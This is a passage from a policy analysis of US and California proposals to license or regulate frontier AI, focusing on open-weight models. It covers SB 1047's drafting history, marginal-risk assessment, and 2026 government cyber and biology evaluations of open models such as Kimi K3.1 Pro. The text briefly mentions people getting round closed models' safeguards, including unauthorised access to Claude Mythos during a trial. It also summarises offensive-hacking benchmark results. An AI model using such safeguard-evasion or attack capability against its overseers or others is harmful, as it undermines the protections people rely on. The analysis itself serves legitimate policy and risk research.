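| Center for AI Policy model bill, 2024 | Yes, by refusing a permit | 10 to 25 years in prison | Fast track for specialised systems; no fee for research or open source; existing systems exempt | No sponsor at launch; revised in 2025 |
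| Romney framework, 2024 | Yes, by refusing or restricting a licence | Not specified | Open-source licence for low-risk models | Led to the December bill |
| Romney bill, 2024 | Yes, by prohibiting deployment after review | 10 years in prison; fines of up to $1 million a day | None | Died at the end of that Congress |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | No, if the developer cooperates | Fines of at least $1 million a day | None | Referred to committee |

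The Romney framework would license only low-risk frontier models for open-source deployment. It contains no penalties and was never a bill, so AI Frontiers exaggerates, in this case, when it warns that such proposals would criminalise uploading and even downloading open models. The bill that followed replaced the framework's tiers, including the explicit open-source licence, with a single power to prohibit. Its prison term applies to a person who knowingly deploys a prohibited model, but downloading one and running it privately would not be an offence.

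People who modify what they download are in a worse position. The Romney bill counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, so a hobbyist who adapted an openly released one would have to implement standards for safeguarding weights that anyone can already download. The 2025 bill covers a person who "owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce. A company that downloads an open model normally has a licence to use it but does not own it, though a court might have to decide whether the company counts as an owner. A company that substantially modified one could also receive a request for training data that only the original developer has. The bill allows officials to ask for less, and they probably would, but few small companies could rely on that when the minimum fine is $1 million a day.

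The model bill is the only one of the five texts that would punish users. According to Mowshowitz, using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour carrying six months to a year. Mowshowitz also points out that, oddly, ignoring the permit system altogether is a lesser crime than training a model after a refusal. The bill's exemptions would not have helped much. The fast track, with a form of less than two pages, is for products such as self-driving cars, fraud detection and weather forecasting, not general-purpose models. The bill would waive the fee for open-source applicants, but that is of little use to someone who cannot meet the criteria.

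The model bill also covers models well below the frontier. A training run of 10^24 FLOP or more would put a model in the "medium-concern" tier, where the developer must register its training plan and test the model every month. Eight of the nine open models whose compute is estimated above, including the Swiss universities' Apertus, used at least that much. They would not have needed a permit unless they scored 80 per cent on one of the bill's chosen benchmarks or otherwise qualified as high-concern.

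None of the five became law. Blumenthal had hoped for a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The model bill had no congressional sponsors when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) presents a successor that bases permits on private audits. AGORA lists the Romney bill as defunct. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) records no action on the 2025 bill after it was introduced and referred on the same day, though a draft summarised by Senator Blackburn's office includes an evaluation programme of the same name at the Department of Energy.

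### A ban, or a test that some models fail

Mowshowitz supports strict licensing, but he agrees with its open-source critics about its effect on open-weight models. He concludes that an open-weight model fails five of the model bill's eight deployment criteria. Its developer cannot trace it, keep it out of particular countries, prevent dangerous modifications or shut it down, and users can fine-tune away whatever alignment it had. The bill directs officials to weigh the risks and benefits of open-source systems fairly and to make no automatic determinations. Mowshowitz thinks this clause contradicts everything around it. He argues that if the criteria mean anything, a high-concern model with open weights "must be illegal, period".

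The argument can be extended to milder laws. AI Frontiers points out that closed developers can comply with licensing more easily because they control the use and custody of their models. Suppose two companies bring models with identical abilities to a regulator. The closed company can offer account checks, filters on dangerous requests and the power to cut off a customer as evidence that it has reduced the risk, while the open company can offer only the model. The regulator may therefore approve the closed model and refuse the open one, although the law applies the same rules to both. A special licence for low-risk open models could also prove worthless, because legislators choose the threshold to pick out the models most likely to be dangerous. As abilities grow, fewer and fewer models above the threshold would be low-risk. Eventually there might be none, and the law would then in effect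 ban open release above the threshold, even if its text contained no such ban.

Defenders of licensing can reply that a refusal in this example reflects a real difference in danger. AI Frontiers itself accepts that the access restrictions used by OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower several kinds of risk. Harris argues in *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* that open models deserve no exemptions and that governments should regulate them like other high-risk systems. On this view, the law bars models that fail a safety test, and openness matters only because it affects the result.

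The critics' own evidence supports this reply. AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages". If so, an open model of that time should have passed the Romney bill's evaluation even with every safeguard removed, because the evaluation measures the increase in risk over a baseline. Critics cannot easily argue both that open frontier models are nearly harmless and that a test for harm would exclude them all. If later models do give substantial help to someone building a weapon, the law is meant to stop their developers from publishing them.

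The reply works well for the Romney bill and poorly for the model bill, which makes control over users a criterion in its own right. The reply also depends on who bears the burden of proof. The office in the Romney bill must find that a model poses insufficiently mitigated risks before it can prohibit anything, so a release is lawful if officials do nothing. Under a true licence, including the one in the earlier Romney framework, developers cannot release a model until officials approve it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe an even stricter standard, in which developers release frontier models "only when the government can assure the public that they are aligned and safe". Howard's objection to safety guarantees applies fully to this standard.

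The choice of baseline could also change the result. The Romney bill's baseline is what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model. Once one such model was openly available, a second that was no more dangerous would still be compared with a baseline that excludes both, and could fail even though it added nothing to what the public could already do.

Critics might accept all this in principle and still distrust the officials who would run the test. Under the model bill, officials would score an applicant's resources and reputation, and Mowshowitz worries that they could use this discretion to lock out newcomers or punish companies they disliked. The Romney bill is better on this point, since it requires an explanation for every prohibition and limits the review to five kinds of risk. But it gives the new office a year to write the scoring rules, so an open developer could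 not tell from the bill whether its model would pass.

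## California's SB 1047 and responsibility for modified copies

Even if no official can refuse an open release, a law can discourage it by making the original developer responsible for what other people do with its model. California nearly enacted such a law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, aimed to prevent catastrophic harm, such as harm from mass-casualty weapons or from cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage.

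The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) contains no licensing requirement. A developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training a covered model and test the model for catastrophic abilities before releasing it. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a "covered model derivative", would cause or materially enable a catastrophe. The developer would have judged this risk itself, and the Attorney General could have challenged its judgement in court. Derivatives included copies that other people had modified, so anyone planning to publish weights would have had to consider what others might make from them.

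### How the text changed

Wiener introduced the bill in February and the Legislature passed it at the end of August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions, and critics often attacked wording that a later version changed. Four of them contain the main steps:

| | 7 February | 5 June | 3 July | Final (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same | Same |
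| Shutdown duty | All copies held by "a person" | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Only what the developer controls |
| When a modifier becomes responsible | Never | After using over 25% of the original compute | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost over $10 million |
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous abilities, or follow a strict protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
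| Overseer | New Frontier Model Division | Same | Same, under a new board | Existing state agency, with a new board |

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) could have covered an efficient model that cost little to train, because a model qualified if it matched the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations. The later requirement that training cost more than $100 million removed that risk for small developers. None of the nine open models whose compute is estimated above would have met the final definition, so the dispute was about future open models.

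The shutdown duty caused the most alarm. A developer had to be able to stop its model running in an emergency, and the February definition covered every copy on computers in the possession of "a person", not just the developer. Taken literally, this was a requirement that nobody who had published a model's weights could meet, although a developer could avoid it by establishing that its model had no hazardous capability. The California Legislature's 5 June version fixed the problem. It counted only machines held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, and it excluded models obtained under a standard licence, which is how nearly everyone gets an open model.

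The problem returned in the California Legislature's 3 July version, which applied the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", including unmodified copies, but also to "a covered model" without that limit. The final text applied the limit to both.

The rules on responsibility for modified copies changed more slowly. At first only the original developer had duties, however much someone else spent on changing the model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) acknowledges that this was a real flaw, because the 16 May text let one developer alter another's model indefinitely without taking over liability. The 5 June version stopped counting a model as a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the original training compute. By July the bill had a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August legislators added the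 $10 million minimum. Anyone who exceeded both thresholds would become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties.

The standard of care became easier to meet. Early versions exempted a developer from most duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, even one that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Few developers could be that confident about a new system. The 5 June version required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed removing the exemption. The final text required "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence law, which compares a developer's conduct with what a careful developer would have done in the same position.

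Legislators also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a new agency that would have received certifications from developers, charged them fees and reset the compute thresholds from 2027. The final text gave the job of resetting the thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency, whose regulations would have needed approval from a nine-member board with one seat for the open-source community.

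### One published model, modified twice

Suppose a company trains a model with just over 10^26 operations, at a cost of just over $100 million, and publishes the weights. A third party downloads the model and spends $1 million on computing to fine-tune it, then $20 million on a second round. At the price the company paid, every $1 million buys about 10^24 operations.

| Spent on fine-tuning | Operations | Over $10 million? | At least 3 × 10^25? | Developer under the final text |
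|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 × 10^24 | No | No | Original company |
| $20 million | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Original company |
| Just over $30 million | Just over 3 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Third party |

The original company is responsible under SB 1047 in both cases. The $20 million project passes the cost test but buys only two-thirds of the necessary operations, and adding the first $1 million makes little difference. If computing prices fell enough for $20 million to buy 3 × 10^25 operations, the third party would become the developer. Only computing counts toward the $10 million, at market cloud prices, so spending on salaries or data would not shift responsibility to the third party. Short accounts of the bill often leave out the compute test. Brookings, for example, describes the bill as covering models fine-tuned for over $10 million.

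Under SB 1047, a company would be liable for harm caused by a modified copy of its model only if the company had broken one of its duties, for instance by failing to take reasonable care. Victims could still sue the third party for negligence, because the bill left other laws in place.

In the final text, a fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes cheaply fine-tuned copies, including the one in the $1 million case. The exclusion is probably a drafting slip, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters of the bill prepared, treats any modified version as a derivative. The company could not have relied on this wording, because the bill also prohibited releasing a covered model that was unreasonably likely to "materially enable" a catastrophe, and required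 the company's protocol to address later modifications whatever they cost.

If the third party spent enough to become the developer, the original company would mostly not be responsible for the modified copy. But the company would still have to consider in its protocol whether people could use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

### Reasonable care without control

Under these tests, the publisher of a covered model would be responsible for almost every modified copy. The publisher's legal risk would depend on what a court considered reasonable care. According to Brookings, committed people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A careful developer would know this, so a jury might decide that publishing a model with dangerous abilities was careless, whatever safeguards it had at release.

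One factor for judging care would have put open developers at a disadvantage, though it was not conclusive. A court could have compared a developer's protocol with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. Many of those would have been closed developers, whose protocols can rely on control over customers.

The developer also could not have passed the risk to its users. Open-source licences routinely disclaim liability, but SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to people in exchange for access. Fines would have been capped at 10 per cent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation, or about $10 million if the compute cost $100 million, and at 30 per cent for later violations. Damages had no such cap and would have mattered more than fines in a disaster costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

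Some compliance costs might also have continued indefinitely. A developer would have had to keep its protocol and test records while the model was publicly available and for five years afterward, and pay for an annual audit. A developer can retire a closed model, but other people may keep sharing an open one for decades. These costs would have been small compared with the cost of training, so they would have deterred developers less than the liability.

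The definition of "critical harm" reduced developers' liability by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own actions did not cause or materially enable. But information available only from another covered model did not count as available elsewhere. As with the baseline in the Romney bill, the developer of a second open model could therefore be liable for harm from information the public could already get from the first.

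The best reply to the worry that SB 1047 would deter open release is that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care. Wiener (2024) made this argument to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up funder Y Combinator. Anyone harmed by a model of any size can sue its developer under existing law, Wiener wrote, whereas SB 1047 would let only the Attorney General sue, and only developers of the largest models. On this view, the bill would deter open release only to the extent that it goes beyond existing law. Brookings reached the same conclusion.

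The bill did go somewhat beyond existing law, though. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. The bill would also have added a public prosecutor and a written protocol for judging the developer's conduct. Wiener's letter also understated the change by claiming that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. According to Brookings, the bill at that point still let the Attorney General sue over negligent practices before any harm, and legislators changed this only later, at the request of the AI company Anthropic. Even the final text required harm or an imminent threat only for fines and not for injunctions, so the Attorney General could arguably have asked a court to stop a release in advance.

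### The objections and the versions they addressed

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published the best-known attack on 6 August, when the 3 July version of the bill was current. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because people would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete. Four days earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out that the bill's text exempted models outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty only if they were derivatives.

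Wiener had already told the firm that a recent amendment made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. Marcus gave Li the same answer in *Dear Fei-Fei*. That was plainly the intention, but the wording was ambiguous, as Brookings also concludes. The August amendment fully addressed the objection.

The law's duties applied to developers, and a person became a developer only by training a covered model or fine-tuning one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore wrong to claim that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law because the definition of a derivative had no minimum cost. The firm also counted at least three existing models above the threshold, including Llama 3.1 405B, but it used the totals for training them from scratch, and the threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was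 already covered. The firm was right that the fine-tuning test had no dollar minimum in July, though the $10 million test later added one.

Andrew Ng's strongest point, in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, was his warning that the new agency could change the fine-tuning threshold at will, until even small teams had to hire auditors. The July version of the bill would have let the agency change the threshold starting in 2027. The final text still let officials change the number of computing operations in the threshold, but not the $10 million spending minimum, which protects small teams well.

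Ng's other complaints are weaker. He feared that developers could go to jail for misjudging harms that even leading researchers cannot predict, since they had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener answered that perjury requires a knowing lie, not an honest mistake, and legislators later removed the perjury provision. Ng also quoted a duty to protect "all covered model derivatives" from misuse and unsafe modification, with an ellipsis after those words. In the July version, the next words are "controlled by the developer", which exempts the copies that an open developer cannot protect. Ng's general complaint about vagueness is stronger. A future jury would have to decide much of what "reasonable" care means, and volunteers without revenue can't easily pay for legal advice.

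Meta had the most at stake because it was the American company most likely to publish a covered model. In a June letter, it objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reported that Meta also argued developers would be liable for scenarios they could not prevent, and would therefore stop releasing models openly. Fortune (2024) listed Meta's Yann LeCun among the bill's opponents who feared that developers would be liable for how customers modified their models.

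This objection survived the amendments better than any other. When SIIA (2024), a software trade association, made it in May, the bill had no point at which responsibility for a modified copy passed to the modifier. The later tests created one, but set it so high that Meta would still have been responsible for nearly every derivative of a covered Llama model. "Liable for scenarios they could not prevent" is still an exaggeration, because a developer who had taken reasonable care would not have been liable. The difficulty is that an open developer who finds a dangerous ability has fewer ways to take reasonable care, and may have to remove the ability or keep the weights private.

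University researchers were divided. CalChamber (2024) reported a statement of opposition from faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students across the University of California. Researchers at Caltech called the required confidence in safety "virtually impossible", according to Brookings, but the version of the bill they addressed already said that the "reasonable assurance" it required did not mean certainty. Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI but conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. Students and researchers would still have had fewer open models to study if Meta had stopped publishing its largest ones. In researchers' favor, the bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, though it depended on later funding.

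Other academics supported the bill. Bengio (2024), replying to Li, called SB 1047 "positive and reasonable" and technically sound. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* said that many of its signatories worked with open-weight models daily and valued them for research. It compared the bill to safety rules for food, medicines and buildings, whose makers often have to test their products before release. The comparison supports holding developers responsible for what they release. It gives less support for holding them responsible for modified copies, since a drug company is not usually responsible for what a stranger turns its medicine into.

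### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said it did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

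Newsom's veto message does not mention open models, the shutdown duty or responsibility for modified copies. The closest it comes is a general concern about curtailing innovation. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the idea that the state had no role. The veto therefore lends little support to critics who thought the bill would end open release. His main objection, that the bill covered only the largest models, could lead to a law that worries them more, because smaller models are the ones that universities and independent developers can afford to train. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, again covered only the largest models.

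## Measuring the risk that an open release adds

The Romney bill and SB 1047 both excluded other covered models from the baseline for judging a model's danger, and that choice can decide whether an open model passes. A regulator who counted all the harm a model might assist, rather than only the marginal risk its release adds, would refuse almost any capable model, open or closed, because nearly every useful technology helps some criminals.

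### Six steps and a subtraction

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure for assessing open models. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish such models, including Meta and EleutherAI. The calculation underneath is a subtraction, done separately for each threat:

marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without the release)

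R is the expected harm, or the chance of a given disaster, over a period such as a year.

An analyst begins by naming the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then describes the risk and the defences that exist already. Together these give R without the release. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases:

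| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states find flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already use free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already do this |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down |
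| Evidence of added risk | None found of successful use by attackers | Many real incidents; users can tune a model to depict one person |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can run the same tools on their own systems | Hard, since the models run on ordinary devices |
| Uncertainty | Assumes defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already published will stay in use |

They judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. The second result is a problem for frontier licensing because the clearest proven harm from open models came from image generators, many of which could run on a phone or a laptop, and a threshold such as 10^26 operations would never cover models that small.

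Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had left at least one step incomplete. Those six did not establish on their own that open models had added to the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of, and that it offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

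### The choice of comparison

"Without the release" can describe several different situations. As an invented example, suppose that publishing a new model would bring the yearly chance of some disaster to 1.10 per cent, and that a regulator permits any release that adds no more than 0.15 percentage points to that chance.

| What people would otherwise have | Risk without the release | Risk added | Result |
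|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 0.70% | 0.40 points | Refused |
| Web search and closed models | 0.85% | 0.25 points | Refused |
| Web search, closed models and earlier open models | 1.00% | 0.10 points | Permitted |

The model is the same in every row. A web-search baseline measures what AI as a whole has contributed, so it attributes to the latest developer risk that others created. The Romney bill came close to this baseline. The last row uses the world as it is when the developer applies, and it measures most literally what the release changes.

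Comparing open models with closed ones is difficult because the result depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. An open model that is only as capable as a closed one still adds risk if the closed developer blocks most misuse and nobody can block misuse of the open one. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people get round their safeguards too. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, makes the same point with a recent case, in which members of a Discord group gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos during a limited private trial. The fair comparison is therefore with a closed model as criminals can actually use it, rather than with the fully guarded version or the unguarded one that researchers often test.

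### The American report of 2024

The US government applied this reasoning in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, wrote the report on models with widely available weights that President Biden's executive order on AI had requested. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models without mandating restrictions on them. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency considered the risks specific to open weights, not the general risks of AI.

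Opponents of licensing could fairly cite this as an official finding in their favour, but it concerned only the evidence at the time. The report warned that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), and it offered "relatively little insight" into future models. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency also wanted the government to track how long open models took to match closed ones in ability, and to keep restrictions available as a response. President Trump rescinded the order behind the report in January 2025.

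### Small steps that add up

The main objection to marginal risk is that a regulator can approve a series of small increases that add up to a dangerous total. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1.0 per cent and the rule is still that a release may add no more than 0.15 percentage points to the risk at the time. If ten developers, one after another, publish models that each add 0.1 points, all ten pass and the yearly risk doubles to 2.0 per cent. The rule does not limit the number of releases, so it does not limit their combined risk.

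The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment that the UK government coordinated with experts from about 30 countries, warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one, which it calls a "boiling frog" scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning.

A regulator could fix this by comparing every release with the original baseline of 1.0 per cent. The first model would pass because it brings the risk to 1.1 per cent, but the second would fail because it brings the risk to 1.2 per cent, 0.2 points above the baseline. In effect, all developers would share a single allowance of 0.15 points, and whoever publishes first would use up most of it. A cumulative cap is more flexible. The regulator could keep the limit of 0.15 points per release and also allow no more than 0.5 points in total, which would admit five of the ten models.

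Both repairs have problems when a developer outside the regulator's jurisdiction releases a model. If a foreign model added 0.5 points, it would use up the whole allowance before any domestic developer applied. A fixed baseline would then exclude every domestic open model, even one that added nothing to what the foreign model already offered. A carefully drafted cap could avoid this by refusing a release only if it adds to the risk while the total is over the limit.

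The 2025 report recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much risk is tolerable, then compare marginal risk with that stable threshold. It also notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low as models improve. In the example, if defenders removed 0.1 percentage points of risk between one release and the next, the total would stay at about 1.0 per cent, though people would be safer still with the better defences and no releases.

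Advocates of open release can also question whether each of the ten releases adds 0.1 points. Someone who already has one capable model gains little from nine more like it, so a release adds that much only if the new model can do something its predecessors could not. This objection removes much of the worry about many similar models, but it doesn't apply when each new model is markedly more capable than the last, as testers found in 2026.

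### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers cannot observe R directly, so they measure substitutes. A common one is the lag, which is how long ago the best closed models first had the abilities that the best open model has now.

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks this lag in *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings. In May 2026 it estimated the lag at four months on its general index, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems that require ten years of specialist experience. It also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into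 step by step. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it trailed the US frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Who measured, and when | What they measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average of leading models | About 3 months |
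| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

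DeepSeek V4 Pro appears twice, with lags of five and eight months, so a law that referred to "the lag" would have to name the test. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to using a single figure because it hides which abilities open models have and lack. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosts that may degrade their performance, which would overstate the gap.

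Even so, every estimate in the table is under a year, and the 2026 safety report reaches the same conclusion. This limits what a licensing authority can achieve by refusing a license. If it blocks one open model and developers beyond its reach keep publishing, the public will probably have a comparable model within months. AISI argues that those months are still valuable because defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to prepare.

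The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing evaluation requirements on how an open model compares with the closed frontier. Models that exceed the frontier would get the most intensive evaluation, those that match it would get standard evaluations, and those well below it would get light measures. This would spare nearly all university models the heavier evaluations. But if the closed frontier keeps rising, a model "well below" it in 2028 could be far more dangerous than one that matches today's frontier, and would still get only light measures.

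### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, British and American government testers reported on the model. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes two tests.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

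The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it a way in. But the test network had no active defenders and included a deliberate path for the attacker to find. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate evaluation, also found a clear improvement over GLM-5.2 on long attacks, but no verified successes on its hardest set.

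A licensing authority could have defended either approving or refusing this release, depending on which models it compared Kimi K3 with. Kimi K3 offered attackers no new raw ability compared with closed models, so an authority using that comparison would probably have approved the release. But it was a substantial advance on earlier open models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, so an authority comparing it with those models might have refused. Moonshot published the weights, which have 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

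The reassuring part of that assessment was out of date within months. In October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It released the weights in November. On 8 December the British institute published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), which compares the model with one Anthropic had released in June. The institute used three new ranges with stronger security. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) says that one of them, Doing Life, imitates a small company that has followed basic official advice, with live antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods switched off. Kimi K3.1 Pro broke through in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in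 two, a difference too small to rank them. Neither model finished the hardest range, as AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also notes.

Testers switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot offers it and refused nothing. The two models are therefore equally capable but pose different risks, since an ordinary Anthropic customer would meet safeguards that a Kimi user would not. Faisal puts the cost of a successful Kimi attack at about $42.

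Moonshot's curbs may have partly worked, because the model might have scored higher without them. But a licensing authority could not have relied on the company's announcement and would have had to test the finished model itself. Even such a test may miss some of the danger. AISI suspects that its July tests slightly underestimated open models because nobody had tuned them for the work.

According to AISI, the gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July while open models have become more capable. This is a real case of the boiling-frog pattern. Each new open model looks about as far behind the closed frontier as the last, but an attacker with a laptop and a rented server can do more each time.

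With Kimi K3.1 Pro already public, an American open model of the same ability would add little risk, so a test that compares a release with what is already available would permit it. A developer is most likely to be refused if its model is better than any existing open one. Lambert concludes more broadly that banning such models in one country achieves little when criminals can download them from another. He has a point about any purely national ban. But every developer can excuse its own release by pointing to someone else's, and ten developers who all reason this way produce the doubling described above.

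### Biological weapons, test scores and uplift

The evidence on biological weapons is less direct because nobody can responsibly test the whole attack. The closest substitute is an uplift study, in which researchers ask people to plan or carry out a related but harmless task and compare those given a language model with those who have only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early uplift studies from 2024, which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information an attacker would need. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker must also obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory.

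Models have improved a great deal since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Open models are close behind. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on troubleshooting and on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Two earlier open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score.

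On these figures, gpt-oss-120b added almost nothing to what open models already offered, and AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was less capable than the leading closed models. The added risk could be quite different when measured against web search. The scores cannot settle this, because they measure what a model knows, and a licensing authority needs to know how much further a malicious amateur would get with the model's help. An uplift study measures that directly but takes time and volunteers, so an authority with a deadline such as the Romney bill's 90 days would probably rely on test scores. That would tend to overstate the danger of a model that answers questions well but cannot help with the practical work.

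*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. When the estimate is this uncertain, the licensing decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose testers can establish only that a model adds between 0 and 0.3 points of yearly risk, and the limit is 0.15. The model would be licensed if the authority had to prove that it exceeds the limit, but not if the developer had to prove that it is within the limit.

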